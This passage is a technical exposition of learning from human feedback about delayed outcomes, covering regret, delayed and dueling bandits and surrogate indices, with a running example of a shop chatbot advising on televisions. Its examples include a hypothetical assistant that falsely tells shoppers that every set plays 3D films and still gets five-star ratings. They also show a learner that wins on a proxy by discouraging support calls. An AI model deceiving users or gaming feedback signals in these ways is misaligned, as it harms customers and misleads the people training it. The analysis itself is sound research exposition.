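# Learning from human feedback about delayed outcomes: problem formulations and theoretical results

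## What it means for feedback to come late

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which people judge what an AI system does and an algorithm adjusts the system so that its later behaviour is judged better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the approach as a response to goals that are hard to specify, because people often cannot write down what a good answer is but can say which of two answers they prefer. Early applications were mostly control problems. The release of ChatGPT made the approach famous, and it is now a standard stage in training language models.

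The simplest accounts of learning from human feedback assume that people give feedback promptly and can see everything that matters when they give it. This is roughly true for a poem or a summary. But whether advice about a purchase or a medical treatment is good depends on what happens afterwards. People who rate the advice immediately have to guess the outcome, and waiting to see it delays learning.

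### A shopper and three televisions

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study a simulated shop. A shopper wants a television that can play 3D films and would rather pay less. The shopper sees three prices, while the shop's chatbot assistant also sees a table of features.

| Choice | Price in US dollars | Plays 3D films, in the shop's table | Score of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television A | 1,807 | yes | 0.82 |
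| Television B | 1,475 | yes | 1 |
| Television C | 953 | not specified | −1 |
| No purchase | – | – | 0 |

The scores follow the rule that Liang and colleagues use for a shopper's true benefit. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a set without the required feature scores −1. Any suitable set scores the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price paid, so A scores 1,475/1,807, or about 0.82. C scores −1 on the added assumption that it turns out not to play 3D films.

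Suppose the conversation has four turns, and in the second the assistant claims that all three sets play 3D films. The shopper buys C, which costs $522 less than B, and gives the conversation five stars. In the original set-up, the shopper learns the truth right after the purchase. Real deliveries take longer, so suppose instead that the shopper discovers the problem three weeks later and changes the rating to one star.

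The five-star rating is a *foresight judgment*, an evaluation given before the outcome is known, so it contains a prediction. The one-star rating is a *hindsight judgment*, given after the shopper has seen the outcome. The *outcome* is the consequence that determines how good the advice was, in this case whether the television does what the shopper needed.

### The timeline

```
Day 0           Day 0        Day 0            Day 21           Day 22
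answers 1-4 --> purchase --> early rating --> 3D film fails --> late rating
(actions)                    (judgment)       (outcome)         (judgment)
```

Three separate difficulties sit on this line, and they depend on where the judgment falls and how much it covers.

| Order of events | In the example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Action, judgment, outcome | The shopper rates at the checkout | Prediction: the rating rests on a guess about the television |
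| Action, outcome, judgment, with other decisions in between | The shopper rates on day 22 | Delay: the assistant has advised other shoppers in the meantime |
| Many actions, then one judgment | One rating covers four answers | Credit assignment: the rating does not single out the answer that did the damage |

If the assistant serves 200 shoppers a day, it holds 4,200 conversations in the 21 days before the first buyer's outcome comes in, and it may repeat the false claim about C in each one.

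Reducing one of these difficulties tends to worsen another. A shop could ask for a rating after each answer, which would remove the delay and tie every rating to a single action, but the shopper would then make four predictions instead of one, each based on less information. If the shop waits until day 22, the shopper no longer has to guess about 3D films, but the rating comes three weeks later and still covers the whole conversation. The shopper would also still have to predict later events, since the screen might fail after a year. Liang and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by showing evaluators simulated outcomes before they rate.

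### States, actions and returns

The theory of late feedback takes its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions. A *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment, which for the shop's assistant is the feature table and the conversation so far. An *action* $a$ is what the learner does next, which here is to give one answer. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy.

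A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution $\rho(s_1)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is less restrictive than it looks, because the state can always include the whole past, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*. A state that includes the full conversation is an example.

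One run from start to end is an *episode*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon* $H$, which is 4 in the example. The *trajectory* $\tau$ is the record of all states and actions in the episode. Its probability multiplies the choices of the policy by the responses of the world:

$$p_\pi(\tau)=\rho(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The learner controls only the factors $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$. How a shopper reacts to an answer belongs to $P$.

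The *return* from step $t$ adds up the rewards from there to the end of the episode, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{H-t}r_H .$$

Murphy's illustration uses $\gamma=0.99$. A reward of 1 then counts for $0.99^{15}\approx 0.86$ if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17, so the agent gains slightly by reaching the reward sooner. With $\gamma=0$, only the immediate reward counts. When the horizon is short and known, $\gamma=1$ is a common choice, and the television example uses it from here on.

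Discounting and delayed feedback are different, though easily confused. The discount factor determines how much a late reward is worth, while feedback delay determines when the learner finds out about a reward. If the news about television C took six weeks instead of three, the return of the conversation would still be −1.

The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. If nine in ten shoppers buy C after the false claim and the tenth buys nothing, the value of the state just after the claim is $0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times 0=-0.9$. If the assistant had instead said that the table does not specify 3D for C, and eight in ten shoppers had then bought B, one had bought A and one had bought nothing, the value would be $0.8\times 1+0.1\times 0.82+0.1\times 0\approx 0.88$. A learner who knew these two values could correct the second answer without waiting for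 any delivery. But the learner has to estimate them from outcomes that are three weeks away.

*Outcome feedback* is one score or label for a whole trajectory, such as −1 for the conversation. *Process feedback* is a separate score for every step. Much of the theory assumes that every step has a reward, called the *latent reward*, even if nobody observes it. A total of −1 alone doesn't settle credit assignment, because the latent rewards of the four answers could be $(0,-1,0,0)$ if only the false claim is to blame, or $-0.25$ each if all four are equally to blame. Only comparisons across many trajectories can tell these cases apart.

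Standard practice with language models removes most of this structure. Lambert lists the changes: the prompt serves as the state and the whole response as a single action, the response does not determine the next prompt, one reward covers the full response, and there is usually no discounting. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same simplification as a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem with one action per round and no influence on the next round. This suits a single question and answer but fits the shopper badly, because what the shopper asks in turn three depends on what the assistant said in turn two.

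### Counting the cost of learning

Theorists use two main measures of how well a learner does. *Regret* is the total value lost while learning, compared with always acting optimally. If $V^*$ is the expected return of the best policy and $\pi_k$ the policy in use during episode $k$, the regret after $T$ episodes is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\bigl(V^*-V_{\pi_k}\bigr).$$

Suppose the best policy is worth 0.88 per shopper. An assistant that averages 0.38 over its first 100 shoppers, 0.78 over the next 100 and 0.88 from then on has a regret of $100\times 0.5+100\times 0.1=60$ after 200 shoppers, and its regret doesn't grow after that. Theorists usually ask how fast regret grows with $T$. Regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ comes to 100 after 10,000 episodes, an average loss of 0.01 per shopper, and the average keeps falling as $T$ grows. If regret is proportional to $T$, the average loss stays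 constant.

*Sample complexity* is the number of episodes needed to find a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the best policy is worth 0.88 and an algorithm needs 400 conversations to find one worth at least 0.78, its sample complexity at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is 400. If sample complexity grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is common, halving the tolerance to 0.05 would raise the number to 1,600.

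Delay affects regret and sample complexity differently. Regret includes the loss from every shopper served badly during the wait. If a policy loses 0.5 per shopper and stays in place for the 4,200 conversations before the first outcome, it adds 2,100 to regret. Sample complexity counts episodes, not elapsed time, so a method can need few episodes and still be useless to a shop that must wait three weeks between rounds of learning.

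The source of the episodes matters as much as their number. An *online* learner chooses its own actions and observes the results, so it has to balance exploring (trying an uncertain option to learn about it) against exploiting its current estimates. An *offline* learner receives a fixed set of episodes recorded under some earlier policy, and it cannot gather new data to correct its mistakes (*Revisiting Generative Policies*, 2024). For example, if a shop's old assistant recommended the cheapest television to everyone, the shop's records may hold a million conversations and still contain no evidence of what happens when a shopper hears the case for B.

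Even online, a learner observes only the consequences of its own actions. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor, who sees how patients respond to the treatments prescribed but not how they would have responded to others. In the shop, there may also be no outcome to observe, because a shopper who leaves without buying has no television to take home.

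### From comparisons to a trained policy

People are often more comfortable comparing two things than scoring one, so many methods collect comparisons. To learn from these, an algorithm needs a rule that connects a preference to underlying values. The usual rule is the *Bradley–Terry model*, the assumption that the probability of preferring one item is a logistic function of the difference in their values:

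$$P(\tau\succ\tau')=\sigma\bigl(R(\tau)-R(\tau')\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the value of a trajectory to the judge. Suppose a conversation that ends with the purchase of B is worth 1 and one that ends with the purchase of C is worth −1. The difference is 2, and $\sigma(2)\approx 0.88$, so a judge who knows the outcomes prefers the B conversation about 88 times in 100. The other 12 are attributed to noise. Adding 5 to both values doesn't change this probability. Liu and colleagues conclude that, in general, comparisons can identify only differences in reward, not its absolute level.

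The formula has no term for time, so the timing of feedback matters only through what the judge knows when comparing. A judge who still believes that C plays 3D films will consider it the cheapest suitable set and give it a score of 1, while B scores only $953/1{,}475\approx 0.65$. The probability of preferring the B conversation then drops to $\sigma(-0.35)\approx 0.41$. The preference has flipped even though the judge is equally careful and has the same tastes both times. An algorithm that receives only the label cannot distinguish a changed belief from a changed taste.

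*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, turns such comparisons into a policy in three steps.

1. Collect comparisons. People see pairs of responses or conversations and mark the one they prefer.
2. Fit a reward model. This is a function $\hat r$, usually a neural network, that assigns a score to each response. Training makes the loss $-\log\sigma(\hat r(\text{preferred})-\hat r(\text{rejected}))$ small on average. A pair that the model scores correctly by a margin of 2 costs about 0.13, and one that it scores wrongly by the same margin costs about 2.13.
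3. Optimise the policy. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy whose responses get high scores from $\hat r$, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is needed because $\hat r$ is only an estimate, and a policy that moves too far can produce responses that score well for bad reasons. Lambert counts the steps differently. His three steps begin with training a language model to follow instructions, and he treats the comparisons and the reward model as one step.

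All three difficulties of late feedback arise in step one, when someone decides what the judges see, when they see it and how much each label covers. Step three uses only the fitted $\hat r$, so if the comparisons came from shoppers who believed the claim about C, better optimisation will produce more conversations like that one.

### Reading upper and lower bounds

Most theorems in this field are bounds on regret or sample complexity. An *upper bound* guarantees that a particular algorithm has at most the stated regret, or needs at most the stated number of episodes, on every problem that satisfies the assumptions. The algorithm may do far better in practice, and a large upper bound may only reflect a crude proof. A *lower bound* means that for every possible algorithm, there is some problem satisfying the assumptions on which it has at least the stated regret or needs at least the stated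 number of episodes.

Foster and Rakhlin express both through one quantity,

$$\min_{\mathrm{Alg}}\;\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\;\mathrm{Reg}_T(\mathrm{Alg},M),$$

the regret of the best algorithm on the problem $M$ that is hardest for it, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of problems under consideration. To prove an upper bound, one exhibits an algorithm. To prove a lower bound, one has to reason about every algorithm at once, which is usually harder. If the best known upper bound for the television problem were 1,000 conversations and the best lower bound 100, the true requirement would lie somewhere between, and a reader could not say whether the algorithm or the analysis was at fault. When the two agree up to a constant factor, the question is more or less settled for that $\mathcal{M}$.

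The set $\mathcal{M}$ matters as much as the number. One common restriction is *realizability*, the assumption that the true reward or value function lies in the class the learner searches. A guarantee that assumes realizability does not apply to a shop whose reward model cannot represent what shoppers care about. Lower bounds also depend on $\mathcal{M}$, and on what the learner may observe. A proof that no algorithm can learn quickly from one rating per conversation would not rule out fast learning for an assistant that also receives a rating for each answer.

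## Judgments that arrive after further decisions have been made

In the television example, the assistant advises about 4,200 other shoppers before the first buyer's outcome comes in. Theorists model this situation as a *delayed-feedback bandit*. The learner has $K$ options and acts for $T$ rounds. At round $t$ it picks an option and earns a reward, but it observes that reward only at round $t+D_t$ and must keep choosing in the meantime. For the shop, a round is one shopper and an option is one way of answering the question about 3D films. No round affects the next, so the model isolates the effect of delay from credit assignment. Regret is the difference between the total reward of the best single option and the learner's total reward.

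How much delay harms learning depends mostly on how the rewards are generated. In the *stochastic* version, each option has a fixed distribution of rewards, and each round's reward is drawn independently from it. The *adversarial* version allows any sequence of rewards, including one that an opponent has designed to mislead the learner. Rewards from shoppers whose tastes drift with prices and fashions fall somewhere in between.

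### When rewards can change at any time

Suppose that every reply takes exactly $d$ rounds. For this case, Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002) proposed taking an algorithm that works without delay and running $d+1$ copies of it in turn. With $d=2$, copy 1 acts in rounds 1, 4 and 7, copy 2 in rounds 2, 5 and 8, and copy 3 in rounds 3, 6 and 9. The reward from round 1 arrives at the end of round 3, before copy 1 acts again. Each copy therefore receives the reward for one action before it takes the next, as it would without delay.

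The drawback is that the copies share nothing, and each has to learn from scratch on a fraction of the rounds. If the ordinary algorithm has regret of at most $f(n)$ after $n$ rounds, the total is at most

$$(d+1)\,f\!\left(\frac{T}{d+1}\right).$$

For adversarial bandits the usual rate is $f(n)=\sqrt{Kn}$, which gives $\sqrt{(d+1)KT}$. Delay therefore multiplies regret by $\sqrt{d+1}$, or about 65 for the shop.

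Weinberger and Ordentlich also showed that no method can do better when the learner eventually sees the rewards of all options, including those it did not pick. An opponent can keep the rewards constant within each block of $d+1$ rounds and change them between blocks. The first reward from a block arrives only after the learner has made all its decisions in that block, so the learner has in effect made one decision and repeated it $d+1$ times.

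Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, extended the method to varying delays by starting a new copy whenever all existing copies are still waiting for feedback. They also noticed that the argument about blocks fails for bandits, because a learner who sees only the reward of the chosen option can gain information by trying several options within a block.

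Three years later, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, found the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. It is $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$, so the delay adds to the number of options under the root instead of multiplying it. For 10 options and 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the two rates give:

| | Formula | $d=0$ | $d=200$ |
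|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved copies | $\sqrt{(d+1)KT}$ | 316 | 4,483 |
| Best possible rate | $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$ | 316 | 1,449 |

A delay of 200 rounds still makes regret 4.6 times as large.

The better rate comes from a single copy of Exp3, a bandit algorithm that gives each option a probability and lowers it when the option does badly. The algorithm updates as soon as a loss arrives, but by then its probabilities may have changed so much that the loss is a poor guide to the current mix of choices. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prevent this by making the learning rate small enough that no probability grows by more than a factor of $1+1/d$ per round. Over $d$ rounds, a probability therefore grows by a factor of at most $(1+1/d)^d$, which is always below 2.72.

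For unequal delays that the learner does not know in advance, *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) credits Zimmert and Seldin with a bound of order $\sqrt{KT}+\sqrt{D_{\text{total}}\log K}$, where $D_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of all delays.

### When each option's rewards keep the same distribution

In the stochastic version, a reward from three weeks ago is as informative as one from today. Joulani and colleagues exploit this by keeping a queue of unused replies for each option. An ordinary algorithm runs on the queues. When it asks for an option whose queue holds a reply, it gets that reply at once, and no real round passes. If the queue is empty, the learner keeps playing that option until a reply for it arrives. The ordinary algorithm thus works as if there were no delay, and the learner plays each option at most as many extra times as there are replies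 outstanding for it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}(T)]\le \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{no delay}}(T)]+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[G_i].$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the average rewards of option $i$ and the best option, and $G_i$ is the largest number of replies for $i$ outstanding at once. With the earlier figures for the false claim about 3D films, delay adds at most 2,100 to regret, whether the shop serves ten thousand shoppers or ten million.

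The extra regret from delay also depends on the algorithm. The popular UCB algorithm always plays the option with the highest plausible value (its upper confidence bound). Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) prove in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* that, with $K$ options and a fixed delay of $d$ rounds, UCB's extra regret can be of order $Kd$, because it may play one promising option for up to $d$ rounds before feedback shows that it is worse, and then do the same with the next. Successive elimination plays all remaining options in rotation and drops those that are clearly worse, which reduces the extra regret to order $d$. To see 100 replies for each of 10 options at a delay of 200 rounds, successive elimination needs about $10\times100+200=1{,}200$ rounds, while UCB may need $10\times(100+200)=3{,}000$.

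Lancewicki and colleagues also replace the average delay with a quantile. With the median, regret is of the order of the no-delay regret plus the median delay, so a few replies that take years add little regret. If each reply arrives with probability $p$ and is otherwise lost, regret grows by a factor of about $1/p$, or 1.5 if a third of shoppers never answer. These results assume that the delay does not depend on the reply's content.

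### "Not yet" or "never"

Often the learner cannot tell a missing reply from a bad one, although the settings discussed so far assumed it could. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) studies purchases that follow an advertisement. Only purchases are recorded, so a customer with no recorded purchase may still buy or may have decided not to. The paper cites an analysis of data from the advertising company Criteo, in which 35% of purchases came within an hour of the advertisement and about 13% came more than two weeks after it.

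The queues are useless here. Only purchases ever arrive, so every reply in every queue is a success and every option's average is exactly 1.

Vernade and colleagues instead correct the number of attempts. Let $\tau_k$ be the probability that a purchase which will eventually happen has happened within $k$ rounds. An attempt made $k$ rounds ago then counts as $\tau_k$ of an attempt:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\text{purchases observed so far}}{\sum_{s}\tau_{t-s}},$$

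where the sum runs over the rounds $s$ in which the learner played the option. Suppose the assistant gave an answer to 1,000 shoppers one week ago and to another 1,000 three weeks ago, and that 40% of eventual buyers buy within a week and 80% within three. If 60 purchases have come in, the raw rate is $60/2{,}000=3\%$. The corrected count is $400+800=1{,}200$, and the corrected rate is 5%.

Many systems also stop tracking an action after a window of $m$ rounds and miss any later outcome, which statisticians call *censoring*. The correction then uses $\tau_m$ for all attempts older than the window. The lower bound on long-run regret without a window is the same as with no delay, but a window makes the problem as hard as an ordinary bandit with every success rate multiplied by $\tau_m$. For two options with true rates of 0.6 and 0.5, regret must grow at least like $4.9\log T$ without a window.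 If half of all purchases fall outside the window, the lower bound rises to $8.1\log T$, even though regret then counts only the purchases inside it.

The method requires knowing the $\tau_k$. Vernade and colleagues consider this realistic because a company can estimate them from past records. They also assume that all options share the same delays. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu and Vernade, 2020) gives the example of an option that always succeeds but whose reply never arrives, which produces the same data as one that always fails.

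### Defects that show up later than satisfaction

A buyer can report on the first evening that a television works, but a faulty panel may take months to fail. The delay here depends on the outcome, so the replies that have arrived so far are not a fair sample.

Suppose that 90% of buyers of model M and 70% of buyers of model N end up satisfied, and that satisfied buyers report at once. M's defects are obvious, so all of its dissatisfied buyers report within three weeks. N's defects appear slowly, so only a tenth of its dissatisfied buyers report by then. After three weeks, 90% of the reports about M are positive, compared with $0.70/(0.70+0.03)$, or about 96%, for N. N wrongly looks better, and observing more buyers for three weeks would only make that ranking look more certain.

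Lancewicki and colleagues, who mention slow side effects in clinical trials as another case, give the first algorithm for this setting. It widens the confidence intervals to allow for bias in what has arrived. Its regret is of order

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{no delay}}+\log K\cdot d\!\left(1-\tfrac{\Delta_{\min}}{4}\right),$$

where $d(q)$ is the $q$-quantile of the delay and $\Delta_{\min}$ the smallest gap between the best option and another. If the gap is 0.2, the learner has to wait for 95% of replies instead of half. For an exponentially distributed delay with a median of 21 days, that means 91 days, or about 18,000 shoppers instead of 4,200. If more than 5% of replies never arrive, the quantile is infinite and the guarantee is empty. Their lower bound nearly matches, up to a factor of the gap and a logarithm, so a cleverer algorithm could not avoid most of this cost.

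Missing replies can reverse a ranking only if there are enough of them to outweigh the gap between the ranked options. When delay and outcome are unrelated, the missing replies resemble the ones that have arrived, so the learner does not need to wait for them.

### Comparisons that arrive late

In a *dueling bandit*, the bandit version of learning from human comparisons, the learner shows a judge two options and learns only which one the judge prefers. Late comparisons cause an additional problem if the system records a preference for the first option as 1 and everything else as 0, because a missing reply then counts as a vote for the second option.

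Yi, Kang and Li (2024) analyse this case in *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*. In each round the learner picks an ordered pair, and the judge prefers the first option with a fixed probability. The delay before the judge's reply comes from a distribution that does not depend on the pair or the reply. Until the reply arrives, the learner sees a 0. They also assume that one option, the *Condorcet winner*, beats every other option more than half the time, and that the learner discards replies that take longer than $M$ rounds.

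The first algorithm, RUCB-Delay, requires the whole delay distribution. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and half of the replies have arrived. After 100 showings in the order A, B, the record holds about 30 ones, so A appears to lose. Dividing by the 50 replies expected so far gives the correct 60%. After 100 showings in the order B, A, the record holds about 20 ones for B. Subtracting these from the 50 expected replies, rather than from all 100 showings, gives A $50-20=30$ wins out of 50, again 60%. The confidence interval must also widen, here by a factor of two.

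The expected regret of RUCB-Delay is at most of order

$$MK^2+\frac{1}{\tau_1^2}\left(C+\sum_{j\neq 1}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_j^2}\right).$$

Here option 1 is the winner, the gap $\Delta_j$ is the amount by which its probability of beating option $j$ exceeds one half, $C$ depends on the gaps and includes logarithmic factors, and $\tau_1$ is the probability that a reply arrives within a single round. With no delay, $\tau_1=1$ and the bound matches the best known rate for ordinary dueling bandits. But in the experiments of Yi and colleagues the average delay is 100 rounds and $\tau_1$ is 0.01, so the factor $1/\tau_1^2$ is 10,000, which makes the bound of little use for predicting how the algorithm will behave. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{TK/\tau_M}$, and leave open whether any algorithm can achieve this lower bound.

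A second algorithm, MRR-DB-Delay, needs only the average delay. It plays every remaining pair enough times that outstanding replies are a small share of the total, then eliminates the losing options. Its bound grows with $K^2\log T$ instead of $K\log T$, but the average delay enters only as an added term.

Yi and colleagues ran experiments with simulated replies and delays, using preference probabilities from six datasets, including tennis results, the car preferences of 60 people and the sushi preferences of 5,000. Over 100 runs of up to 200,000 rounds, RUCB-Delay had the lowest regret on every dataset except tennis. The uncorrected algorithm it builds on did not converge on any of the six, as expected, since it counts each pending reply as a vote.

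*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to the training of language models. Each round, the learner receives a new set of options, described by features, and picks two. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with an unknown value function $f$, which is either linear in $n$ features or approximated by a neural network. Feedback that takes longer than $M$ rounds to arrive is lost.

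The parameter $\rho$ is the probability that a reply arrives within those $M$ rounds. Wang and colleagues assume that the learner knows $\rho$ and cite earlier work on delays, including that of Vernade and colleagues, for this assumption. If missing replies look like zeros, the learner cannot determine $\rho$ from the number of wins alone, because 30 recorded wins in 100 showings fit a preference of 60% with $\rho=0.5$ just as well as a preference of 30% with $\rho=1$.

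Their correction gives each win for the first option a weight of $1/\rho$ once it has arrived. Write $y_s=1$ if the judge in round $s$ prefers the first option, and let $\omega_s$ be $1/\rho$ if the reply is in and 0 if not. With $z_s$ as the model's estimate of the difference in value, the loss for that round is

$$-\bigl[\omega_s y_s\log\sigma(z_s)+(1-\omega_s y_s)\log\sigma(-z_s)\bigr].$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $z_s$ is $\sigma(z_s)-\omega_s y_s$. With $\rho=0.8$ and a true preference of 60%, 100 showings produce 48 recorded wins on average, each with weight 1.25, for a total of 60. The correction is therefore right on average, but only for rounds older than $M$, because in more recent rounds some replies have not arrived yet and count as zeros. RUCB-Delay avoids this by using a different $\tau_k$ for each age, which requires knowing all of them.

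The errors from the last $M$ rounds reappear in the regret bound, which for the linear case is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{M}{\rho\,\kappa}\,n\sqrt{T}\right).$$

The tilde hides logarithmic factors, and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the differences that can occur. The window length multiplies the regret bound here, although the setting is stochastic and the queueing argument for ordinary bandits gives only an added term. The theorem gives no lower bound, so the factor may come from the proof rather than the problem. The bound is also an odd guide to choosing $M$, because it gets worse as a longer window captures more replies. With geometric delays averaging 100 rounds, a window of 100 captures 63% of replies and gives $M/\rho=158$, while a window of 300 captures 95% and gives 315.

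A bound of the same form holds for the neural version, with an effective dimension in place of $n$, but only for extremely wide networks. The required width grows at least as fast as $T^4K^4$, which is $1.6\times10^{17}$ for 1,000 rounds and 20 options. No real network is that wide, so the evidence for the neural method is experimental.

The experiments cover simulated linear, quadratic and cubic value functions, and a prompt search across 29 language tasks with 500 candidate prompts each. Wang and colleagues report that their method had lower regret than two alternatives, one that leaves out pending replies and one that fills them in with the model's own predictions. The delays were simulated, and a prompt's value was its accuracy on 50 held-out examples, so the results don't show how well the method works with human judges.

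The advantage over leaving out pending replies is also somewhat puzzling, because if the learner can see which replies have arrived, and delay is unrelated to the answer, the arrived replies are already a fair sample and need no correction. Both papers on late comparisons matter most for systems that infer preferences from behaviour, where a missing reply can be mistaken for a choice. A labelling tool in which people click on one of two answers doesn't have this problem.

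### Late feedback about whole episodes

If each round is an episode of several steps, the whole trajectory may arrive $d$ episodes late. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021) study this problem for optimistic algorithms, the family that includes UCB, in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Interleaved copies still work, and still multiply a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ by $\sqrt{d+1}$. If the environment stays the same, a learner can do better by changing its policy rarely. With only ten changes, it can wait before each one until all outstanding episodes have arrived, which adds at most $10d$ episodes under an outdated policy, or 42,000 conversations for the shop.

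The queues are harder to use here, because a learner can choose its action but not the state a shopper will put it in. An older approach includes the outstanding replies in the state of a Markov decision process. Vernade and colleagues point out that with unbounded delays this makes the number of states infinite, so even planning becomes difficult.

None of these methods uses what the learner could observe while it waits, such as a call to customer support on day 10. They also assume that every judgment is correct when it arrives, apart from random noise. Under that assumption, the misled shopper's five-star rating at the checkout counts as ideal feedback because it arrives with no delay.

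## Early signals used in place of a late outcome

Buyers who call customer support in the first ten days are less likely to be satisfied a year later, so a shop can use these calls as an early signal of satisfaction. At 200 shoppers a day, an assistant that learns from calls serves 2,000 shoppers while it waits for feedback on a sale, compared with 73,000 if it waits a year to learn whether the buyer is satisfied. Whether learning from calls leads to the same decisions depends on how the assistant's answer, the call and the buyer's later satisfaction are related.

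Write $S$ for the early signal, $Y$ for the late outcome and $X$ for the context, which is what the learner knows about the shopper before it acts. *Surrogacy*, a condition that Prentice proposed in 1989 for medical trials, requires that once $S$ and $X$ are fixed, the outcome no longer depends on the action $a$:

$$P(Y\mid S,X,a)=P(Y\mid S,X)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine any number of early signals into a single prediction of the outcome, the *surrogate index*:

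$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x].$$

The index can be estimated from older records that contain signals and outcomes, even if they don't record actions. This requires two more assumptions. *Comparability* means that the relation between signal and outcome is the same in the old records as in the new cases. *Unconfoundedness* means that, given the context, the choice of action is as good as random, which a learner can ensure by randomising. Under these two assumptions and the earlier one, an action's average effect on the index equals its average effect on the outcome.

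### When support calls work and when they mislead

Suppose buyers call support within ten days exactly when their television lacks something they need. In the old records, 90% of buyers who didn't call were satisfied a year later, compared with 20% of those who did. The index is therefore 0.9 for a buyer who doesn't call and 0.2 for one who does. The assistant tries three ways of advising shoppers.

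| Answer | Buyers who don't call | Average index | Share satisfied after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the shopper needs, then recommends | 80% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Recommends the bestseller | 60% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Recommends the bestseller and says that support is for emergencies only | 95% | 0.87 | 0.62 |

Surrogacy holds for the first two answers because they affect satisfaction only by changing how many buyers get a suitable set, which the calls show exactly. The index for the first answer is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.2=0.76$, equal to the true rate, and the learner can find the better answer after ten days.

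The third answer discourages calls without making the televisions more suitable. Only 64% of its silent buyers are satisfied, but the index counts each of them as 0.9. A learner that chooses by the index will therefore prefer this answer to the first and lose 0.14 per buyer, or 1,400 over 10,000 buyers. More data will make the learner's estimate more precise without correcting this error.

Surrogacy fails here because of a hidden common cause. An unsuitable set leads to both calls and dissatisfaction, so suppressing the calls leaves the dissatisfaction in place. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index for such hidden causes. Surrogacy also fails if the action affects the outcome by a path that bypasses the signal. If the assistant steers shoppers from Television B to Television A, which also plays 3D films but costs $332 more, the number of calls stays the same while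 each buyer's benefit falls from 1 to 0.82.

Early data alone cannot reveal either failure. Testing surrogacy requires data on the action, the signal and the outcome for the same people, so someone has to wait for the outcome at least once. Athey and colleagues bound the error that a limited failure of surrogacy can cause. If comparability holds, and changing the action at a fixed value of the signal changes the expected outcome by at most $c$, then the estimated effect is wrong by at most $c$. The first answer leads the second by 0.14, so it would still be better if $c$ were less than 0.14.

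Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Over 36 quarters, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. They set aside the long-run Riverside outcomes, estimated the index at three other Californian sites and tried to recover this effect from early data.

| Quarters of early data | Early effect taken as the long-run effect | Surrogate index |
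|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The middle column overshoots because the programme's effect faded. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that practitioners call this kind of estimate an "autosurrogate". It uses the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric, and the middle column is the simplest case. The index does better because the other sites show how early employment relates to later outcomes. But the index needed more than one quarter of data, and the first quarter's data would not have shown that 1.1 was too low.

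*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found a similar contrast with revenue over 18 months. After the first month, effect estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue, but a policy trained directly on revenue from the first months did not detectably beat the status quo.

Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have matched long-run results. This is sensible for programmes that resemble earlier ones, but it offers less protection against an action that works in a new way. Their example is clickbait. In records of informative advertisements, clicks predict purchases, but a clickbait advertisement raises clicks without raising interest in the product. Adding a second signal, such as time spent on the seller's website, would probably reduce the error. A learner that searches for whatever raises the signal is especially likely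 to find actions that raise it without improving the long-run result.

### How much faster a learner can go

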